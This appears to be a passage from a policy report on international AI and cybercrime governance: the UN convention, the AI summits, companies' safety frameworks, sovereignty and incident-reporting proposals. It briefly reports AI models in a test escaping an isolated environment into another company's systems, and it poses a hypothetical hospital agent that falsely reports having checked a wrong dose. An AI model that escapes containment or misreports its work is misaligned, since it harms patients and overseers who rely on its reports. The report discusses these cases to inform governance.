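| Electronic evidence that countries share | For any criminal offence | For offences in the convention and other "serious crimes", with maximum sentences of at least four years |
| Powers over data | Ordering companies to preserve or hand over data; real-time interception | Much the same |
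| Safeguards | National law must protect human rights; a country may refuse political requests | Similar, with an added clause against using the treaty to suppress rights |
| Support | 82 parties in June 2026 | 96 signatures and 3 ratifications by 4 December 2026; needs 40 ratifications |

The Budapest figure comes from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), and the UN convention figures come from Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026).

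Human rights groups and American businesses objected to the treaty before the Hanoi signing ceremony in October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN member states sign cybercrime agreement despite industry, activist opposition* (2025). Rights groups worry that each country decides what counts as a serious crime. If a government punishes criticism of its leader with five years in prison, it could ask another country for the critic's messages. The other country may refuse, but the treaty relies heavily on national law and on officials willing to reject such requests.

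The Budapest Convention covers evidence for even more offences than the new UN convention, so the range of crimes can't be the whole objection. Membership matters more, because a country outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation to join the Budapest Convention, while any UN member can join the new one, including North Korea, which has signed it.

Security researchers worried instead about being prosecuted for their work. They often look for flaws in systems without the owner's permission, and both conventions require governments to criminalise unauthorised access. Governments may limit the crime to people with dishonest intentions, but they don't have to. Azerbaijan chose this limit, according to its reservations in the Dutch government's treaty record, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Verdragenbank). In a country without this limit, a researcher could be prosecuted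 for finding a flaw that the owner would want to fix.

Seventy-two countries signed the convention in Hanoi, and others have signed since, including Canada, Germany and India. The United States has not signed. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention, and all three refused to let other members take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected the three articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, saying they conflicted with Islamic law and its own laws and values. Russia plans to ratify with reservations too, so some of the convention's supporters want to keep considerable control over how it applies to them.

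### A second attempt to cover content

The UN committee that negotiated the convention also has a mandate to draft a protocol with additional offences, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the first proposals. Russia wants to add extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, plus a clause that would cover almost any other deliberate unlawful act online that causes substantial harm. China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI.

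China's proposal would bring AI under the broader idea of information security, because the offence would depend on what an AI system wrote and not on whether anyone hacked a computer. Lies made with AI can do harm, as when a cloned voice persuades someone to send money, but fraud is already an offence. The EU, Norway, the UK and New Zealand want countries to find a gap in existing law before adding crimes. The United States calls the talks premature because the convention is not yet in force (Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*).

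In January 2026 the committee also failed to agree on how outside organisations could take part in meetings of the convention's members. The next formal session is in January 2027, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime.

### Which online risks gained rules?

Governments' most detailed shared rules cover cross-border evidence. Police who investigate hackers need foreign data, and so do officials who investigate dissidents, so the two camps could agree on procedures while disagreeing about what counts as a crime. Progress is slow even here. In June 2026, a newer Budapest protocol on electronic evidence had only four parties, and another 48 signatories had yet to ratify it.

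States expanded their control of content mainly through national law. Russia's "Yarovaya law" of 2016 required telecom companies to keep users' messages and calls for six months and records of those communications for three years. Democracies also restrict some content. The Budapest Convention has a protocol against online racism and xenophobia with 38 parties, not including the United States.

International rules on flaws in widely used software were much weaker. The US National Security Agency kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for use in its own operations. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. The next month, others used it in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that disrupted about a third of health service trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

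The 2015 norms encourage governments to share information about flaws, but no global treaty requires it. National rules sometimes favour the state. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, which could help officials fix them or help spies exploit them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to provide security updates and report flaws that attackers are already using.

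This partly fits the two-by-two table of AI risks. Foreign propaganda has an identifiable author and a state can block much of it alone, so the table predicts strong uptake. Software flaws have no foreign culprit and cross every border, and little binding international law was made to address them. But the table also predicts few shared rules against attacks from abroad, and the 82 members of the Budapest Convention have had such rules for years. Sovereignty is also hard to blame for the neglect of software flaws. Software companies had limited their liability for defects long before 1998, and American spies, whose government opposed the SCO's code, had their own reason to keep flaws secret.

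### Is data safer inside the country?

Many governments present data localisation as a security measure. Since 2015, for example, Russia has required companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers in the country. Storing data locally makes it easier for the home government to obtain, but does little to stop most hackers, who can reach a badly protected server from anywhere. It also doesn't block requests under the CLOUD Act if an American company runs the server.

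Localisation can also make defence harder. The legal scholars Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo concluded that it would weaken 13 of the 14 groups of controls in ISO 27002, an international standard for information security. For instance, a bank that can't send its logs abroad may not notice that the same attacker has broken into its systems in three countries. Their conclusion rests on an analysis of how security teams work rather than a count of breaches. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a localisation law, but there is little evidence of that kind.

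A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's parliament dropped a rule that had kept government data off public clouds. Officials then moved much of the data abroad, and a Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. A copy at a second site elsewhere in South Korea would have saved them. A large country can spread copies across its own territory more easily than a small country or one under attack.

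### What response teams can teach AI testers

Technical cooperation continued while the diplomats argued. The first computer emergency response team opened in the United States in 1988, after a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet. Teams in other countries followed, and in 1990 several of them founded a global association, FIRST. The teams warn one another about attacks, trace infected machines and pass on fixes. Teams from China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea belong to the same regional group, APCERT, which holds a joint exercise every year.

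This works partly because the teams exchange information that both sides can use immediately. If a Japanese team tells its Chinese counterpart that criminals are using a server in China, the Chinese team can shut it down without first agreeing on free speech or the law of war. The 2015 norms ask states not to attack response teams or use them to attack others. The experts also recommended a directory of contacts for serious incidents, which the UN opened in 2024.

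Politics has affected this cooperation. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia is now seeking changes to the UN directory.

The network of AI institutes could copy some of these habits, but it has a harder job. A country that learns of a software flaw can often protect itself by installing a fix. If a foreign institute finds that a company's model can help make a weapon, usually only the company can change the model. The test may also reveal commercial secrets or teach others how to misuse the model. In the United States, the National Security Agency helps set the classified cyber tests, so Chinese testers would have reason to doubt that their American counterparts were separate from the intelligence agencies. American testers would have similar doubts about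 their Chinese counterparts.

Governments could start by promising not to sabotage each other's AI testing bodies or use them for spying, much like the promise for response teams. Testers could then exchange reports of incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems, such as the one at AISI in July 2026, because the receiving country could act on them. They could also compare results on open-weight models, which they can test without a company's permission or access to its secrets. They would still have to keep the most dangerous findings out of public reports.

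## Is it the framing that changes outcomes, or power, money and membership?

Since 2023, governments have talked less about AI safety and more about access and sovereignty, but something other than the new framing may have changed their decisions. If the framing is responsible, a government that adopts the sovereignty frame will do more about dependence, and less about shared risks such as loss of control, than it would have done under a safety frame with the same budget, companies and rivals. This can't be tested directly, so the evidence has to come from comparisons and experiments. It suggests that framing has some effect, but that political interests, competition and the number of countries negotiating explain more of what governments have agreed.

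A new frame can also give people another reason to do what they were already doing. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026) looks at European government agencies that stopped using the software most offices use. Agencies that switched early cited costs and the difficulty of leaving a vendor. From about 2020, agencies cited sovereignty, geopolitical risk and local investment instead. The newer arguments may have persuaded more agencies to switch, but some were already switching without them.

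### The change of government in Washington

If Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 were the main cause, safety language should have held up until then and collapsed afterwards. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in *The Times* that American officials wanted the Paris statement to leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text left out existential risk, but it covered AI's energy use and reaffirmed two UN commitments, and the United States refused to sign it. The French organisers had their own reasons for avoiding existential risk, so American pressure may have changed little.

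The timing is also wrong. The Seoul text of May 2024 already put less emphasis on risk, and India and Canada had committed money to sovereign computing before that.

The US administration that refused to endorse the Paris statement endorsed the Delhi one a year later. The economist Abdel-Hameed Nawar argues in Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that Washington accepts voluntary coordination but rejects anything that might grow into binding global rules. The Paris statement wasn't binding either, so his explanation holds only if American officials feared it might lead to binding rules. Others attributed the refusal to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. Either way, safety was probably not the main obstacle, since the Paris statement contained so little about it.

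Britain's decisions are harder to explain. It complained that the Paris statement did too little on national security. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet thought this might show that Britain was willing to defend what Bletchley had started. But Britain then endorsed the Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention safety. It may simply have wanted to stay close to Washington both times.

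### What the hosts wanted

If the hosts' interests mattered most, each summit should reflect what its host hoped to gain, and the series fits this well. Britain had unusual expertise in testing advanced models and centred its summit on it. France wanted investment, and President Macron announced €109 billion from private sources. According to Campos and Touzet, banners in the main hall in Paris promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and the organisers left the companies' follow-up to their Seoul promises off the programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes presentations on security threats being held in hotels around the city.

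Hosts choose the frames that suit them, so a host's framing is not really separate from its interests. A frame may be how a host gets other governments to discuss what it wants.

But when France chaired the G7 digital ministers' meeting in October 2026, twenty months after the Paris summit, the chair's statement returned to the severe risks that the Paris text had left out. Macron and Trump were in office both times. What had changed was that there had been a summer of AI incidents, and the group was far smaller than in Paris. This comparison suggests that neither the American government nor the host fully explains what the Paris text left out. We can't tell from it whether the incidents or the smaller group mattered more.

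### Competition between companies

We would expect commercial competition to lead companies to weaken their safety promises when rivals catch up, whatever frame governments use, and to promote arguments for moving faster. There is evidence that companies do both.

Anthropic used to promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for externally reviewed risk reports, recommendations for the whole industry and commitments related to competitors.

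Companies have also used the race with China in lobbying. Abiri reports that, in submissions to the US government in 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google wrote of a "global AI competition". Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done" (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). If Sacks is right, money and framing work together, because companies want fewer rules for commercial reasons and officials can cite the race as a public reason to agree.

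Competition explains the actions of companies better than it explains those of governments. California, where many of the largest developers have their headquarters, passed a binding law on frontier models despite the same commercial pressure.

### From 28 countries to about 90

If growing membership were the main cause, joint texts would become vaguer as more governments had to agree, while smaller groups' texts would stay specific. Twenty-eight countries and the EU named cyber and biological dangers at Bletchley. About 90 countries named neither in Delhi, and the G7 chair named both again in October 2026.

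Seoul doesn't fit this pattern. Only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration there, yet it named none of these dangers. China's presence doesn't explain the wording either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China signed the Bletchley text but not Seoul's. The Bletchley text, which the United States also signed, contained the strongest warning in the series.

New members brought different priorities as well as more opinions to reconcile. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* welcomes the wider focus on inclusion but calls the Delhi commitments "operationally thin".

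A large meeting can still produce something specific if some participants go further than the rest. In Paris, 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 governments, joined a coalition on AI's environmental effects, and a project for AI in the public interest got $400 million. Research ICT Africa found no comparable new coalition among governments in Delhi. A larger membership can explain a bland joint declaration, but not why Delhi produced fewer side agreements.

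### Doubts about the early warnings

Governments may also have lost interest because the warnings of 2023 seemed exaggerated. If so, official attention should rise when the predicted dangers appear and fall when they don't.

Critics were already sceptical before Bletchley. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Those doubts didn't prevent the summit from issuing the strongest warning in the series. Attention then declined even as scientists reported more evidence of severe risks, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The G7's renewed interest after the incidents of 2026 fits it better. In Paris, the doubts probably gave the organisers a respectable argument for something they already wanted to do.

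### State laws and summit texts

Binding American state laws on frontier AI advanced while the language of international summits softened. California's law took effect in January 2026, a month before the Delhi summit. If the framing of these summits decided what governments do, we would expect such laws to have stalled.

State legislators have power over companies that do business in their state, but they don't negotiate summit declarations. Their laws show that a frame can dominate diplomacy without dominating every legislature in the same country, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's view that it matters which institution has authority over an issue. But the laws were not about foreign dependence, so they don't show that the sovereignty frame is harmless.

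### Experiments with the public

At the summits, the participants, the hosts and the framing all changed together. In an experiment, researchers can change only the framing.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether stories about human extinction make people worry less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in the UK. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

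The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second, the same headlines lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop suggests the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, but it just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051). It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where 4,800 people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

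The results weaken the claim that extinction stories distract the public. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a minister with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test whether talk of sovereignty reduces concern about safety.

Other experiments come closer to the race and sovereignty frames:

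- GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early survey experiment in which Americans read messages about an AI arms race with China. Most of the messages had little effect. One reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%.
- Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, prompted Germans to think about digital sovereignty and found only a marginal increase in support for building more data centres. When people judged particular data centres, however, they strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. This preference was large even compared with the effect of a substantial rise in electricity prices.
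- Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. Harms close to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern about AI than extinction did.

The German result suggests a sovereignty frame may have little effect because people already have strong views. In a 2026 EU survey, 85% of respondents wanted digital infrastructure under European control, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. Politicians who talk about sovereignty may therefore be responding to public opinion more than creating it.

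But public demand is a poor explanation for the decline of safety language. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. Respondents chose rules that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than rules that prioritised innovation. This preference was among the strongest in the United States, whose government was emphasising innovation, but was not statistically significant in China. Respondents in most countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

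In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that when voters had to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A politician could quote the first poll to support a race and the second to support regulation.

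### Would officials react in the same way?

Officials see the same arguments for years and answer to a party or a minister, so a headline that briefly affects a survey respondent may not affect them at all. But a frame that determines which ministry handles AI could influence officials for a long time without changing anyone's opinion.

In a late 2021 experiment, Schiff and Schiff (2024) worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators about AI. Some emails contained a story, such as the growing rivalry with China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others contained expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The story and expert emails emphasised either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

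In the experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, state legislators engaged 28% more with emails containing expert information and 34% more with emails containing stories than with control emails. Framing the issue around competition or ethics attracted equal interest, regardless of party. This counts against the idea that a race frame automatically wins lawmakers' attention. But clicking on a link takes much less commitment than voting for a law, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT appeared. State legislators also have little responsibility for defence or foreign trade, so national officials might react more strongly to talk of China.

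Lawmakers also seem to respond to only some of the public's concerns. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million tweets about AI from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. Congress tended to follow when the public tweeted more about AI in general or about its economic effects, but not when the public tweeted more about ethics. Schiff cautions that this timing is only limited evidence of cause.

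Officials may also start with different views. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education levels and managerial or professional jobs favored safety less strongly than everyone else. Many senior officials fit that description.

### Whom the safety frame left out

The early summits were selective too. About 165 of the UN's 193 members had no part in the Bletchley Declaration. Ten countries went further on safety testing and later formed a network of institutes: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. None is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

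These governments chose to focus on what frontier models might do in the future. Research ICT Africa argues that this neglects harms already common in poorer regions, such as AI-enabled hate campaigns, discrimination and damage to elections. Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits leading AI companies, because it draws attention to the future power of their products and away from present harms. The companies also helped shape the early agenda, since they attended the summits and were to set their own risk thresholds.

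The Bletchley signatories mentioned bias, privacy and help for developing countries, so the frame was broader than its critics sometimes suggest. But they gave a small group the most specific work, which was on testing and concentrated on severe risks.

Ó hÉigeartaigh defends the narrow focus. Governments could already discuss fairness and shared benefits at the UN, the OECD and the G20, while no other forum concentrated on the most advanced models. Severe risks need technical and security experts, and measures against them can apply to a few developers without burdening the whole economy, which might also make the measures easier for the United States to accept. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks combining every concern in one summit would produce weak results on all of them.

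The results partly support this argument. The early summits led to joint work on testing that has continued after the word "safety" was dropped, while the much larger Delhi meeting produced little that anyone could check. But a small group that agrees quickly also decides which harms to test for. The first institutes did little work on bias, and companies did not promise better testing across languages until Delhi. If governments outside the group had helped choose the tests, testing across languages might have come up sooner.

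Concern for safety extends beyond rich countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Brazil, India and South Africa also preferred safety to innovation, although the preference was modest in India. They asked about AI at work, in policing and in war, which is closer to the agenda Research ICT Africa wants than to testing frontier models for biological weapons risks.

Campos and Touzet mention a compromise in which future summits would have two tracks, one for frontier risks and one for using AI in the public interest. This would keep the technical work manageable. But if poorer countries were welcome only in the second track, they would still be left out of the discussions on frontier risks.

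### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

Many companies only partly kept the promises they made in Seoul, and assuming they kept them fully makes the decline since 2024 look steeper. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul, and four more joined later (METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The original sixteen had to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of them had not fully kept the promise.

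By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had a framework.

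The published frameworks vary a lot in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could already have written much better frameworks.

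No company scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Plans for dealing with loss of control were especially thin and often only described future research. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with a vague document may still have careful engineers, but outsiders can't hold it to precautions it has never described.

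The best-known dispute about compliance involved Google. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document where it normally publishes safety information. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping them and that AISI and other outside testers had examined the model. Google may well have tested the model properly but published the results too late for the public to judge it at release.

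Despite these weaknesses, the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI. This is some of the best evidence that the safety frame made a lasting difference, although Anthropic had published a framework before Bletchley and lawmakers might have used it anyway. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that the legal definition of a violation is still unclear, and it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise only to "consider" a pause.

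## Can governments pursue sovereignty and still govern shared risks?

A government that buys an AI model it can't test has to take the seller's word for what the model does, so even a government that cares only about independence has a reason to care about safety. Eswatini's standards authority launched an AI safety and standards centre with AICE Africa in October 2026. AICE Africa's head, John Kamara, said that sovereignty requires "institutions that can evaluate, govern and improve the systems they depend on", according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* also advises governments to invest in people who can evaluate AI.

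### Safety as part of sovereignty

The argument becomes stronger as models become more capable. If nobody can stop or correct a system, it matters little to a state whether a domestic or a foreign company built it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this to a race for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost all economically useful work. To win, a state would have to avoid war with a rival that felt threatened, keep control of the system, and prevent a few people from gaining too much power through it. The paper concludes that such a race threatens the national security of the states in it.

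Countries outside the race would be in danger too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a state with a decisive lead could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. Rivals might risk nuclear war to prevent this, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which looks at how a leading state could reassure them.

The argument's weakness is that each state still gains by leaving restraint to others. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to build a risky system. Building brings a country benefits worth 10 and adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would do each country harm worth 60. A country's own system therefore harms it by 6 on average, so it is better off building whatever the other country does. But if both build, each gains 10 and loses 12 on average, so both would be better off if neither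 built.

If each country would lose 120 in the catastrophe instead, a country's own system brings it an average loss of 12, and it is better off stopping even if the other country goes ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats the harm from losing control as the key variable, and finds signs that people think this potential harm is growing. Governments that doubt the danger will keep building, however good the argument for stopping is for governments that believe in the danger.

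Most countries aren't building frontier models, but they can still leave the cost of testing to others. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities a week later. Any government could read the results without paying for them. Publishing them is good for everyone's safety, but it gives finance ministers less reason to fund a new institute.

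Few governments seem to accept the argument yet. In a memo, Stanford FSI found that sovereignty debates rarely deal with large shared dangers, which many countries consider remote. When Washington blocked access to Fable 5, people abroad worried mainly about American control and much less about what the model could do. According to the memo, this could change if powerful models spread and cause serious damage across borders.

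### A separate summit track for advanced AI

Governments could start by giving severe risks a protected place at the AI summits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-track compromise. The first track would cover the most capable systems. Its 16 members, including the United States, China, India and the EU, would set its agenda, with leading AI companies as observers. The second track, on AI in the public interest, would admit many more countries, and the summit host would set its agenda.

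A new summit host can currently drop its predecessor's topics without explaining why. The previous, current and next hosts would instead plan together, and a small permanent staff would keep records and track promises. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits.

The plan needs no treaty, but the 16 members would have to agree to take part, and the United States and China matter most. It could bring loss of control, cyber misuse and biological misuse back into leaders' texts. It might still not properly cover surveillance and discrimination, because the first track is about advanced models and the second is mainly about opportunities.

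None of the 16 proposed members is in Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part at Bletchley but would move to the second track. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a small group may seem illegitimate, but think it is more likely to reach concrete results. Two of the paper's 30 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would probably get a seat as an observer.

The plan could also fail without anyone rejecting it, since each host would keep the final say over its summit's results. Switzerland could try the two tracks in Geneva in 2027. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, reports that people consulted about that summit were frustrated with declarations that nobody carries out. A separate track would not solve that problem unless its members agreed to report what they had done.

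### An African agenda for AI safety

Countries outside the leading group could instead build their own capacity to test AI. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, have a five-part plan for doing this across Africa:

- Governments would base AI policy on human rights, with legal protection for the people most exposed to harm.
- An African AI safety institute would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
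- Schools, universities and public campaigns would teach people how AI works and how to recognise false content.
- An early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
- The African Union's 55 members would hold a yearly forum, with a mandate of at least ten years. It would track incidents and bargain collectively with technology companies.

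The plan would give more attention to language exclusion, discrimination, and accidents that occur mainly under local conditions. A test in English won't reveal that a medical chatbot misunderstands a question in Oromo. Frequent power cuts can make a diagnostic tool unreliable even if it worked in the laboratory.

African governments could begin without permission from the United States or China, but they have little existing work to build on. The Global Index on Responsible AI found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed, although its data end in November 2023. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI institutes, but no African country had a dedicated institute when Segun and colleagues wrote.

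Africa also has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and large open-weight models are expensive to run. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each. An African institute could run open-weight models without the developer's permission, but it would need the developer's cooperation for closed ones.

Politics could be as big an obstacle as money. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Uganda, whose police say it helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. An institute that depends on African governments for funding may hesitate to investigate their police. Independent funding and a right to publish its findings would help.

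The Eswatini centre is a modest beginning, since its testing laboratory is still only proposed and the centre will first concentrate on modernising the standards authority itself. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, has proposed a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies (Whitehead, 2026, *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*). That mechanism might bring more money and computing power, and BRICS includes China, which the Western-led network of institutes does not.

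### Access in return for tests and incident reports

Most governments want access to frontier AI, and Stanford FSI suggests that the United States offer them assured access in exchange for safety and security commitments. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiated access guarantees, along with open-weight models and pooled regional capacity. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* treats access and safety as two of its three main priorities.

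This would add duties to the "trusted partners" idea that diplomats discussed at Evian. An agreement might include these terms:

- The supplier's government gives members notice and reasons before it cuts off a model, except in a narrowly defined emergency.
- Testers from member countries can examine models in their own languages and for their own public services.
- Developers and users report serious faults to a shared incident desk by fixed deadlines, and the desk warns every member.
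- Buyers protect models from theft and help investigate misuse.

Two governments and one developer could start, and others could join later. As with the influenza bargain, the parties would do best to agree on terms before an emergency. The design would help most with accidents and misuse, and it could reveal early signs of loss of control. It would do little to slow a race, because a developer could keep all its promises and still build a more dangerous model every few months.

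Trust is the biggest obstacle. Stanford FSI notes that many countries don't see Washington as a credible long-term partner, and a new president could cancel the agreement. Some buyers have leverage, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, but they may be able to use it only once before suppliers find alternatives. Poorer countries with little to offer could be left out.

Even countries without a frontier developer can set conditions for using a model in their markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls such places AI middle powers if their markets, regional influence or regulations give them some leverage over developers. It also reports that Leicht, who criticises their current strategy, thinks using domestic rules to restrain frontier developers is now counterproductive. An access agreement partly answers Leicht's objection because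 the buyer offers useful information as well as making demands.

The two sides may also want to discuss different risks. According to Stanford FSI, many governments whose immediate worry is jobs are unconvinced by warnings of catastrophe. An incident desk that accepted only reports of cyberattacks and dangerous weapons would be of little use to them.

### A fault in forty countries

Suppose hospitals in forty countries use an AI agent that runs on an American company's frontier model to update patients' medication lists. After a routine update, the model sometimes restores an old dose when two records conflict, then reports that it has checked the entry. A pharmacist in Nairobi discovers that a patient has received twice the correct dose and become seriously ill.

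Today, the hospital can turn the agent off immediately and complain to the company that sold it. That company may look for a mistake in its own software before contacting the model's developer. The developer can withdraw the update everywhere, but might not hear about the problem for days or weeks.

California's law probably wouldn't require a report, since it mostly leaves out ordinary accidents. The developer would have to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious incident in Europe, but it's less clear whether harm to one patient in Kenya would count. Kenya's government could tell hospitals to stop using the agent, but would struggle to establish whether the model was at fault. The network of institutes shares testing methods, but its members have no duty to pass on such reports. Other governments might learn about the fault from the news, or after it harms their own patients.

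Now suppose all forty countries have joined an access agreement. Hospitals must report serious harm within a day, and the developer must then warn every member within 72 hours. The table compares the two situations.

| | Learns of it today | Learns of it under the agreement | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in Nairobi | Monday | Monday | Turn off the agent |
| Developer | When the seller passes on the complaint | Tuesday | Withdraw or correct the model everywhere |
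| Kenyan government | If the hospital reports it | Tuesday | Suspend use in Kenya |
| US government | If the developer or the press reports it | Tuesday, through the incident desk | Press the developer for a correction |
| EU AI Office | If the developer reports it as a serious incident | By Friday | Restrict the model in the EU |
| Other member governments | Probably from the news or a company notice | By Friday | Warn their hospitals and suspend use |
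| Testing institutes | Probably from the news or a company notice | By Friday | Reproduce the fault and check the correction |

The agreement gets warnings to hospitals sooner, but only the developer can correct a closed model. If the hospitals had used an open-weight model, the developer could publish a correction, but each hospital or its supplier would have to install it.

A hospital might also hide faults because it fears a lawsuit, or a developer because it fears a fine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "safe harbour" rules, which can reduce penalties for organisations that find a problem through systematic audits, report it promptly and correct it. Such rules would have to exclude deliberate or reckless behaviour, or companies could escape responsibility by confessing quickly.

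Developers sometimes disclose serious incidents without such an agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped an environment it believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation about five weeks later, on 26 August (cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). That would be a long time for a hospital to wait for an investigation's findings.

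### An international inspectorate

An access agreement couldn't reveal a dangerous model that a government or company was training in secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that might detect one. National institutes would first run tests and agree on common safeguards. The agency would later monitor whether countries followed those safeguards, and eventually inspect data centres.

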